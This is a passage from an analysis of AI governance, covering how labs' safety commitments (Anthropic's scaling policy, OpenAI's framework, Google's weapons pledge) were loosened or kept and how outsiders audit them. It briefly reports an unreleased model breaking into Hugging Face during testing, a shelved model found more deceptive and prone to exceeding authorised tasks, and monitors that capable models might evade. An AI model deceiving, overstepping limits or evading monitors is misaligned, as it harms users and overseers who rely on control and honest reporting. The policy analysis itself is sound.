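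Spreading responsibility can also leave nobody responsible. Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, studied a multinational with more than 50 largely independent business units. The group's charter of AI principles formally applied to all of them, but the group was still building a central way to check compliance. Some units measured fairness, while others looked only at performance. High-risk projects often had no single escalation path, and a unit might deal with an incident without telling the rest of the group.

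Jafari Meimandi and colleagues reject a single central ethics board because they expect it to become a bottleneck. They propose that the corporate group set minimum standards and define roles, that a central team supply tools and training, and that each unit apply them and report incidents. The proposal is plausible but untested. Five of its nine authors work for the luxury group LVMH, so they have a stake in an arrangement that suits large groups.

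Product teams can probably run most of the tests themselves. The power to grant exceptions is harder to hand over, because a manager responsible for both the launch date and the deletion rule can exempt the product whenever the two conflict. A company that closes its specialist team could still give that power to someone whose bonus does not depend on the launch.

### Signs that a requirement has no owner

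An employee, an auditor or a regulator can look for these signs without any technical knowledge of the system:

- Two managers give different names when asked who could stop tomorrow's launch over this requirement.
- The named owner has to ask the product manager for the money to run the test.
- The first review took place after the team had trained the model.
- The test log shows failures, but the record of exceptions is empty or its entries have no end date.
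- The owner changed jobs months ago, and the old name is still on the document.
- The owner's performance review covers launches and revenue but doesn't mention the requirement.
- The system depends on a supplier, and the contract does not specify who must fix a failure or who pays for it.

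## Keeping a commitment when it is costly

An owner with the power to stop a launch still works for a company that can change the rule. Since 2023, frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have promised to hold back models that they cannot make safe enough. No law required these promises, and the labs later withdrew or loosened several of them. But in the autumn of 2026, two labs delayed models on safety grounds.

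### The four parts of an if-then commitment

A lab usually makes such promises in a safety framework, its published policy on testing its strongest models for severe risks and acting on the results. The core of a framework is the if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated measure if a model reaches a stated capability. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

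The format appealed to people who disagreed about how dangerous AI was. Someone who thought the risks were remote could still agree that a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon would need strong safeguards.

Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The document is the closest thing to a common text, and it has the same four parts as Anthropic's policy did in 2025.

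| Part | Seoul commitments | Anthropic's 2025 policy on biological weapons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability threshold | The company decides at what point a severe risk would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards | The model could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make a weapon |
| Evaluation | The company assesses the model's risks before deployment and, as appropriate, during training | Tests of biological knowledge, and trials of how much the model helps people |
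| Safeguard | Measures that keep the risk below the threshold | Filters on dangerous requests and answers, and better protection against theft of the model |
| Condition for stopping | "In the extreme", the company does not develop or deploy the model | The company pauses until the safeguards are ready |

If the evaluation can't establish whether a model has the capability, the condition that triggers the commitment is never clearly met. And if the commitment has no condition for stopping, a lab that fails to build the safeguards can continue anyway.

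The Seoul text leaves each company to fill in all four parts. The company chooses the threshold, arranges the tests, judges whether its safeguards are adequate, and faces no penalty for getting any of this wrong. The text is therefore a template for technical requirements that no outsider can enforce.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The company defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it did not yet know what models at those levels would be able to do. Anthropic (2026) had listed eight versions of the policy in its revision log by July 2026.

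| Version | Date | Main changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promises to pause if safeguards are not ready, except in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Tests models every six months instead of every three; widens the exception to cover less careful competitors |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Splits the threshold for AI that can do AI research into two levels |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrows the ASL-3 security standard |
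| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause; adds regular Risk Reports and a Roadmap of safety goals |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold; adds that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the trust that oversees Anthropic request outside reviews of Risk Reports |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |

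The early breaches were minor. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It then doubled the interval between tests, arguing that rushing made them worse. That may be true, but the company had broken a rule and then relaxed it without needing anyone else's agreement.

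In May 2025 the policy worked as intended. Anthropic could no longer make a good case that its newest models posed little biological risk, so it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the work on version 3.0, believes the company would not have achieved such strong filters without the policy. The work needed many teams with other priorities, and a public commitment gave them a common reason to help. But that same month, Anthropic made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet. The standard had already excluded theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and version 2.2 of the policy excluded sophisticated insiders in general.

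The promise to pause was far more demanding than a filter. In the old wording, which Williams and Freund quote, Anthropic promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 removed this promise. Version 3.1 then clarified that the company may still pause "in any circumstances in which we deem them appropriate". Any company may do that, so the new sentence doesn't bind Anthropic to anything.

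A footnote in the old policy always allowed Anthropic to depart from its promise. In 2023 the exception was narrow, and Anthropic's example was a reckless "bad actor" close to causing a global catastrophe. From version 2.0, the exception applied if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors had weaker ones. Under version 3.0, it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if others do so or if it has a clear lead. Protecting its models against theft by hostile states, which the old policy would have required at higher levels, is now a recommendation to the whole industry.

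This is hard to reconcile with the Seoul text, which Anthropic signed and which has no exception for competitors. The company could argue that the text lets it choose its own threshold for intolerable risk, and that it may take competitors into account when it sets that threshold.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time one finishes. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but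 it had only a weak case with such uncertain evidence.

Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness than safety. Some of the safeguards were beyond what any single company could achieve. A report by the research institute RAND describes protection against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 so that compliance would be easy, but decided this would undermine the point of the policy.

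Karnofsky goes further in his defence, arguing that a promise to pause unilaterally was never a good idea because some competitors would treat a pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He also thinks the promise distorted Anthropic's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have halted the company's main work, so staff were under enormous pressure to find that it hadn't. He doesn't believe they made unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure himself. He would rather set ambitious but achievable goals. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the widespread impression that the policy bound it.

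Many people who work on AI safety were angry. Some replied that Anthropic's employees had repeatedly told them the policy was binding, and that people had chosen careers partly because of this. Others argued that if a company can change a promise whenever its leaders think keeping it is a bad idea, it has promised nothing. Some pointed out that Anthropic's leaders stood to become very rich. Others complained that a company that believes incentives are forcing it to drop safety measures should be publicly pleading with governments to stop everyone.

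Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more favourable. As they see it, Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, which in its view would have left it unable to do useful safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the exit, which would have rewarded it for arguing that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and published more about its risks, which is the option they prefer. They still worry that other labs will drop their promises without publishing more, and that Anthropic mostly assesses itself.

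The new Roadmap illustrates both the openness and the self-grading. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal system that would find ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, based on its own comparison of the system with the results of reward programmes that ran from April to September.

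### How much was incentive

In May 2025, Anthropic was unsure whether its models had crossed the biological threshold but applied the safeguards anyway, at what it called reasonable cost, so ambiguity alone did not prevent compliance. It dropped the requirement at the higher levels, where the tests were just as uncertain and the cost was far greater.

Better tests alone would not have preserved the commitment to pause either. With perfect measurements, Anthropic would have known when a model crossed a higher threshold, but it would still have had no protection against theft by hostile states. Its argument that pausing would give less careful competitors the lead would also have been just as strong. So the incentives seem to account for most of the decision.

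Measurement probably mattered indirectly, because clear proof of danger might have persuaded governments or other labs to act, and a company would then have lost less by pausing. Ambiguous results also gave a company that did not want to pause a defensible reason to conclude that it hadn't reached the threshold. The RAND finding explains why Anthropic could not promise perfect security, but not why it could not promise to pause, since a company can always stop training.

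Later events fit Karnofsky's account of distorted judgement. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its latest model did not cross the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, although it found a crossing increasingly difficult to rule out. Two weeks later, in version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic removed that threshold and kept the higher one, which is roughly the point at which AI doubles the pace of progress in AI.

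On 9 November, Anthropic stated in a system card (the document a lab publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards) that its newest model did not meet this remaining threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told US regulators that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second the company's overall progress.

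Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to wait for evidence from a finished model before making such an announcement. Under version 3.0, meeting the threshold committed it to pursue the relevant goals in its Roadmap. The company was more forthcoming once the admission had less serious consequences, as one would expect from Karnofsky's argument. His critics can fairly reply that Anthropic removed the pause nine months before announcing that it had met the threshold.

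### OpenAI's compute pledge and its clause on competitors

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to give its new Superalignment team, over four years, 20% of the computing power the company had "secured to date". *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had never fulfilled the pledge and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote on resigning that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after making the promise.

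The pledge was vaguer than it sounded. Suppose a company has secured 100 units of computing power when it makes such a promise, then uses 100, 200, 400 and 800 units over the next four years.

- 20% of what it had at the start: 20 units, or 1.3% of the 1,500 it uses.
- 20% of what it uses each year: 300 units.

The two readings differ by a factor of 15, and the words "to date" support the smaller one. OpenAI could still measure whether it kept the commitment, because a company can count the hours its chips spend on each team's work. The obstacles were that OpenAI had promised the team a scarce resource that its product teams also wanted, and that no outsider could check the records.

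In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Anthropic's policy. If another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI's safeguards must also remain more protective than the other lab's.

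The public acknowledgement is an improvement on loosening the rules quietly. But OpenAI decides whether a competitor's safeguards are comparable, and "more protective" could mean only slightly more. If every lab adopted such a clause, the least careful one could lead all the others to lower their standards.

### How OpenAI released a model it had rated "Critical"

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. It had found that its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the highest in the framework. During testing, another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had underestimated what that model could do and so had not been monitoring it.

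OpenAI paused training on Astra for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. It also required a new monitoring system for reinforcement learning on its strongest models. The system checks every token and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds roughly 20% to the computing bill, a large cost that OpenAI accepted after a break-in.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. In expert-led tests, it built working attacks on a browser and the core of an operating system, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is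 dated 3 September, and the company released the model that week.

OpenAI could release the model because "Critical" describes what a model can do, not how much risk remains once safeguards are in place. The 2025 framework only required OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level, and OpenAI could decide for itself when they were. OpenAI restricted the released version to defensive uses in cybersecurity. ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026) reports that OpenAI is opening the more advanced functions in stages, through a programme for defenders called Daybreak.

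So OpenAI seems to have followed its framework as worded, but the wording had become less demanding. The original version, from December 2023, required a second rating for the risk that remained after safeguards, and allowed release only if that rating was "medium" or lower. The 2025 version replaced that rating with a judgement that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The original might also have allowed Astra's release, but OpenAI would have had to rate the remaining risk.

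OpenAI was also applying the framework to Astra just after announcing that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. InfoQ notes that the system card reports a substantial decline in how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning, which matters because monitoring was one of the safeguards.

### Google's weapons pledge

Google's case involves hardly any measurement. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project for analysing drone footage, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue. These included weapons or other technology whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

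Google removed the list in February 2025. The executives who announced the change, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. In the new principles, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Some cases were borderline, such as cloud services that an army uses partly for targeting, but others, such as guided missiles, were easy to recognise without a benchmark. Google did not claim that the pledge had been too hard to interpret. It replaced a prohibition that outsiders could often check with a promise containing the word "appropriate". Google cited competition between countries as its reason and may have been sincere, but the change also allowed it to seek defence contracts that the old list ruled out.

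### Two delays in autumn 2026

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The *Wall Street Journal* found that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks users authorised.

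The model failed a test and OpenAI gave up a planned launch, which is how a release gate should work. The loss was limited, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI also set the standard and ran the tests itself, so it could probably have passed the model without any outsider being able to show a breach.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls the delay very substantial, because leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic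 announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he may extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that it had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. Outsiders can't rule that out, but moving so many people away from building models would be a large sacrifice to make for a pretence.

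Amodei also promised that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. He wants a law requiring every lab to wait 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much time these steps would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to estimate how much later superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would arrive.

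| Measure | Estimated postponement |
| --- | --- |
| One six-week delay in pretraining | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research (Lifland); 37 days for superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days for superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |

The pretraining delay has little effect because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, and the run that starts in January can use whatever the researchers have learned since November. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. But researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker, so even 60 days per model adds up to about four months. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might provide "an extra year or two". In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic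 is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) can hardly find words for how inadequate he considers 14 days.

Both estimates come from the same model of AI progress, so their rough agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. They also measure only time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay will be useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive just three days later.

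### Does competition defeat unilateral promises?

Anthropic's argument for version 3.0 is one form of a general claim that no lab can keep a costly safety promise alone. It has four premises:

1. Keeping the promise costs the lab time, money or computing power.
2. Competitors will not accept the same cost, and they are close enough to overtake it.
3. A lab that falls behind loses what it cares about most, such as profit or influence over how others build AI.
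4. Getting out of the promise costs less than keeping it.

If all four hold, the lab will abandon the promise when it becomes costly.

Keeping a commitment has real disadvantages, as OpenAI's monitoring shows, but they vary, and investors don't always punish companies for them. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after Amodei announced the delay. The announcement did not cause a collapse, but the rise doesn't prove that investors like delays, because the company had been listed for less than two weeks and there were rumours that it had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

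The assumption that competitors will never slow down looks weaker than it did in February. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on labs to improve their models more slowly. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Agreeing in public is easy, but OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra about two weeks later, and Anthropic then delayed its next model. Neither lab faced a competitor that was moving at full speed with no safety problems of its own. These accounts describe no comparable restraint by Chinese labs. Amodei believes US labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of them, which leaves room for a delay of weeks but not of years.

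Amodei weakens the third premise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "race to the top", in which responsible labs attract talented staff and others copy their practices to compete. He thinks this works best for the leading lab, but concedes that it still works to some extent for a lab that isn't in the lead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues from this concession that if a lab can improve other labs' practices from second place, it has less need to race for first, and that its racing pushes everyone else to go faster.

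The fourth premise is the best supported. Anthropic amended its policy, Google deleted its list and OpenAI closed the team to which it had promised computing power, and none needed anyone's permission. Their reputations suffered. Anthropic lost the trust of some of its closest allies, but it sold shares to the public nine months later.

The argument therefore works best for promises with an open-ended burden. A pause "until the risk is acceptable" might last for years, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before it had to keep it. The labs accepted limited burdens, such as ASL-3 filters, a missed release or six weeks without pretraining.

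Anthropic's clearest delays also came when it had no policy promising to pause. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that, before the policy existed, the company held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety. The 2026 delay came after version 3.0 of the policy had removed the promise. Critics who expected Anthropic never to pause were too pessimistic, but both delays depended on the judgement of the people in charge, and different leaders could have gone ahead under the same policy.

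### Reading a commitment for exits

A reader can predict much of this from the wording of a commitment by looking for the ways out of it.

| Exit | Example | Wording that would narrow it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free amendment | Anthropic revised its policy seven times in under three years | Changes take effect 90 days after publication and never apply to a model already in training |
| Competitor clause | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor's safeguards are not comparable | A named outside body must confirm what the competitor has done |
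| Self-graded threshold | Anthropic decides whether it has met its AI research threshold | An outside evaluator can also declare the threshold met |
| Undefined term | "Acceptable levels", "sufficiently minimize" | A test on which two assessors with the same evidence would agree |

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period has a definite length, but it still leaves the company most of these ways to avoid the commitment. The company adopted it "as an experiment", so it can end the experiment at any time. The period applies to a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", and Anthropic decides which models do. It starts "after training", although labs often go on adjusting a model for months. The ban covers "research aimed at improving the capabilities" of future models, which may not include a tool that makes all the company's programmers faster.

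A tighter version might read: "For 14 days after the last change to a new model's weights, nobody may use it on our training code, data or experiments, except for the safety tests listed below. This applies to every model that scores higher than our previous release on a named index. We will give the access logs to an outside evaluator and publish any change to this rule 90 days before it takes effect." Anthropic could still break that promise, but the evaluator could detect this from the logs.

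## Checking from outside whether a commitment was kept

Few safety promises come with access logs or an outside evaluator. To check whether a company has kept a promise, outsiders usually have to decide what would count as keeping it, then search the company's own publications for evidence. Several groups have done this for the largest AI companies. In September 2026, six companies promised to hire outside auditors.

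### From eight promises to thirty questions

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments "an important bridge to government action". Some of them called for outside oversight, but Fortune (2023) noted when the first companies signed that the commitments didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

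*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used public evidence to check whether each of the 16 companies had kept its commitments.

1. They split each commitment into yes-or-no indicators based on its own wording, 30 in all.
2. For each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, they collected what the company itself had published up to the end of 2024. They did not use leaks or press reports.
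3. Two researchers independently scored every pair 1 or 0, and each gave a source and a quotation.
4. The whole team settled the disagreements and made the criteria more specific as they went along.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test models for dangerous abilities and other risks | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
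| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% |
| Research societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Use AI to address society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple scored lowest with 13%, or four points.

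Weight security has two averages because the paper scores the software company Palantir inconsistently. The text lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero, but the tables give it 100%. The other 15 companies' scores total 267 percentage points, so the average is 267 / 16 = 17% if Palantir gets zero and 367 / 16 = 23% if it gets 100%. Weight security has the lowest average either way. Readers can trace the inconsistency because the researchers published every score.

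### Is "empower trust and safety teams" decidable?

In the commitment on societal risks, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", among other things. Wang and colleagues turned it into four questions:

- Does the company empower its trust and safety teams?
- Does it advance AI safety research?
- Does it take steps to advance privacy?
- Does it take steps to protect children?

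Twelve companies earned the point for safety research, but only Google and Inflection earned the one for empowering teams. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two highest scorers overall, did not. The researchers looked for a named trust and safety team, and for documents indicating that the team had adequate resources, authority to address risks, or both. Google and Inflection had included trust and safety assessments in their launch preparations and had authorised their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users.

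Two assessors would probably agree on whether a company names such a team, but they could easily disagree on whether the team's resources are adequate, since the criterion has no threshold. Microsoft also scored zero, although its public standard already required product teams to report sensitive uses of AI to a central office. Another assessor might have accepted that office as a team with authority.

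An outsider could more easily check whether a company document names a team that can stop a launch without the product manager's consent than whether that team is empowered in practice. The document would still be a proxy for empowerment, because a company could pass this test with a team of one overworked person.

The two scorers' first verdicts give a rough measure of how decidable the indicators were as a whole.

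- They agreed on 363 of 480 pairs, or 75.6%.
- If each had awarded points at random 53% of the time, they would have agreed on 0.53² + 0.47² = 50%.
- Agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most possible, was (0.756 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.51.

That agreement is only slightly better than the 0.42 for the AI judges who applied OpenAI's Model Spec. Wang and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments, and some of it to how much detail each company had published. It is probably easier to decide whether their final criteria are met than it was with the first ones, but a new pair of scorers would have to test this.

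### What a zero means

A zero means the search found no public document good enough to earn the point. The company may have broken its promise, or it may have kept it and published nothing. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe in detail how it guards its weights. Still, at least one company earned each of the three points for weight security, so some disclosure is possible.

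The points a company earned can also be misleading. Nearly every company did well on marking AI-generated content, partly because those that don't generate audio or images passed automatically. The eight that do averaged 84%. The researchers also gave credit for helpful steps even if a company's other conduct had the opposite effect. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

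They were stricter with companies' accounts of their own compliance. Salesforce, for instance, cited its bug bounty programme, which pays people who report security flaws, but got no point because it did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

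They recommend that future commitments be:

- precise about the goal and about what evidence would show that a company has met it;
- targeted at particular companies or their role in the supply chain, since a promise to protect model weights makes little sense for a company that develops few models;
- open to public verification, for example through a report six months later on what each company did, and whether it would have done so anyway.

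A promise on weight security that followed this advice might read: "Every company that trains its own models will review all accounts with access to unreleased weights by 30 June, close those nobody needs for their job, and publish how many it reviewed and how many it closed."

### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies much more on expert judgement. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and organised it into 37 indicators in six areas. It gave this evidence to seven researchers and governance specialists. Each reviewer decided how to weigh the evidence and graded every company in each area, and the institute averaged the grades.

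Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and Meta got a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

The letter grades make small differences look large. Each score is an average of seven people's opinions, so a difference of a few hundredths means little. OpenAI has dropped from C+ to C since the previous edition, but the Future of Life Institute's summary gives its score as 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. Anthropic's 2.66 was just short of a B−.

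One of the index's main findings, which doesn't depend on the grades, is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. Anyone who has saved the old policies can check this against the new ones, without access to the companies.

The grades themselves are easier to dispute. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, are known for their concerns about advanced AI. A panel with other views might have weighted the same evidence differently. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the seven reviewers broadly agreed or one harsh reviewer lowered a company's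 grade.

Missing answers may also have lowered some grades. The institute sent every company a survey, and the four that did not respond (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) all finished in the bottom five.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models. Mistral publishes its models' weights, so businesses can fine-tune the models and add the safety controls they need. It also sees a risk in letting a handful of companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone else. This is a reasonable objection to any indicator that rewards a company for controlling how people use its models. But it doesn't explain why Mistral has yet to publish a full safety framework, which it promised at the Seoul summit and the index still recommends. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, made the same promise, and the index found no published framework from it.

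The Seoul frameworks were due in February 2025, when the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, published a report card on them. It found compliance and quality much worse than it had hoped, and thought the policies differed mostly in how vague they were. Meta, for example, promised protection against theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Google wrote that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. The group described its grades as one opinionated view and asked readers not to take them too seriously.

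Anyone can check whether a company has kept a promise to publish a safety framework by seeing whether the document exists. Because the promise required only publication, Meta and Google could keep it with frameworks that left them free to do less on safety whenever it became too expensive or competitors did less.

### What an auditor with access could add

Published documents show what a company has written about its practices. If the maker of a voice assistant announces that it deletes recordings within 24 hours, an outsider can confirm that the policy exists, but only someone with access to the storage, including any contractor's servers, can check whether the recordings are deleted on time.

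The same is true of model weights. One of the 2023 commitments was to limit access to people whose jobs require it. Wang and colleagues could look only for a published statement about this. An auditor could ask for a list of every account with access and compare a random sample with the staff records. Suppose there are 1,000 accounts and the auditor checks 60 without finding a fault. If 5% of the accounts broke the rule, the chance of such a clean sample would be about

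0.95^60 = 0.046, or 4.6%.

The auditor could therefore be about 95% confident that fewer than one account in 20 broke the rule, provided the list was complete. To be sure of that, the auditor would need to inspect the servers rather than rely on a spreadsheet from the company. The reviewer of Meta's housing ads had the same problem with the totals Meta supplied.

Desai (2026), who runs an audit firm that sells this kind of work, adds in *Schellman CEO* that auditors need the freedom to report bad news. If an audit firm helped design the controls it checks, its objectivity is in doubt. If the company keeps major risks out of the audit's scope, customers may mistake a narrow finding for approval of the whole system.

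Access alone would not let an auditor determine whether a vague criterion had been met. An auditor could interview everyone on a trust and safety team and read its budget, and still not know how much money counts as adequate. Some tests are also much harder than counting accounts. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* raises the concern that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. It is far easier for an auditor to confirm that a monitor for deceptive behaviour is switched on than to confirm that it would catch a capable model trying to avoid it.

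### The auditors due by 31 December

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026) describes the accord's four layers in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess them, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

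The accord had no dates until the White House announced the first deadlines on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them, and the last column below is an assessment of how far an outsider could check each one.

| Deadline | Commitment | Could an outsider tell? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether it exists, if the company names it, but not whether it has any power |
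| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Yes, if the company or the auditor announces it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Only if the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Hardly, since a company that holds no meeting can say it aimed to |

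A company can meet the second deadline by signing a contract on December 31. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

It is less clear what the auditors must establish. According to the accord's text, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), they assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The company that built the controls also decides what it intended them to do. A monitor designed to catch half of all attempts to misuse a model is operating as intended if it catches half. The minimum standards due in January could require more, but The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as calling them "minimum internal standards". They are also due a month after the companies hire the auditors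 who might apply them.

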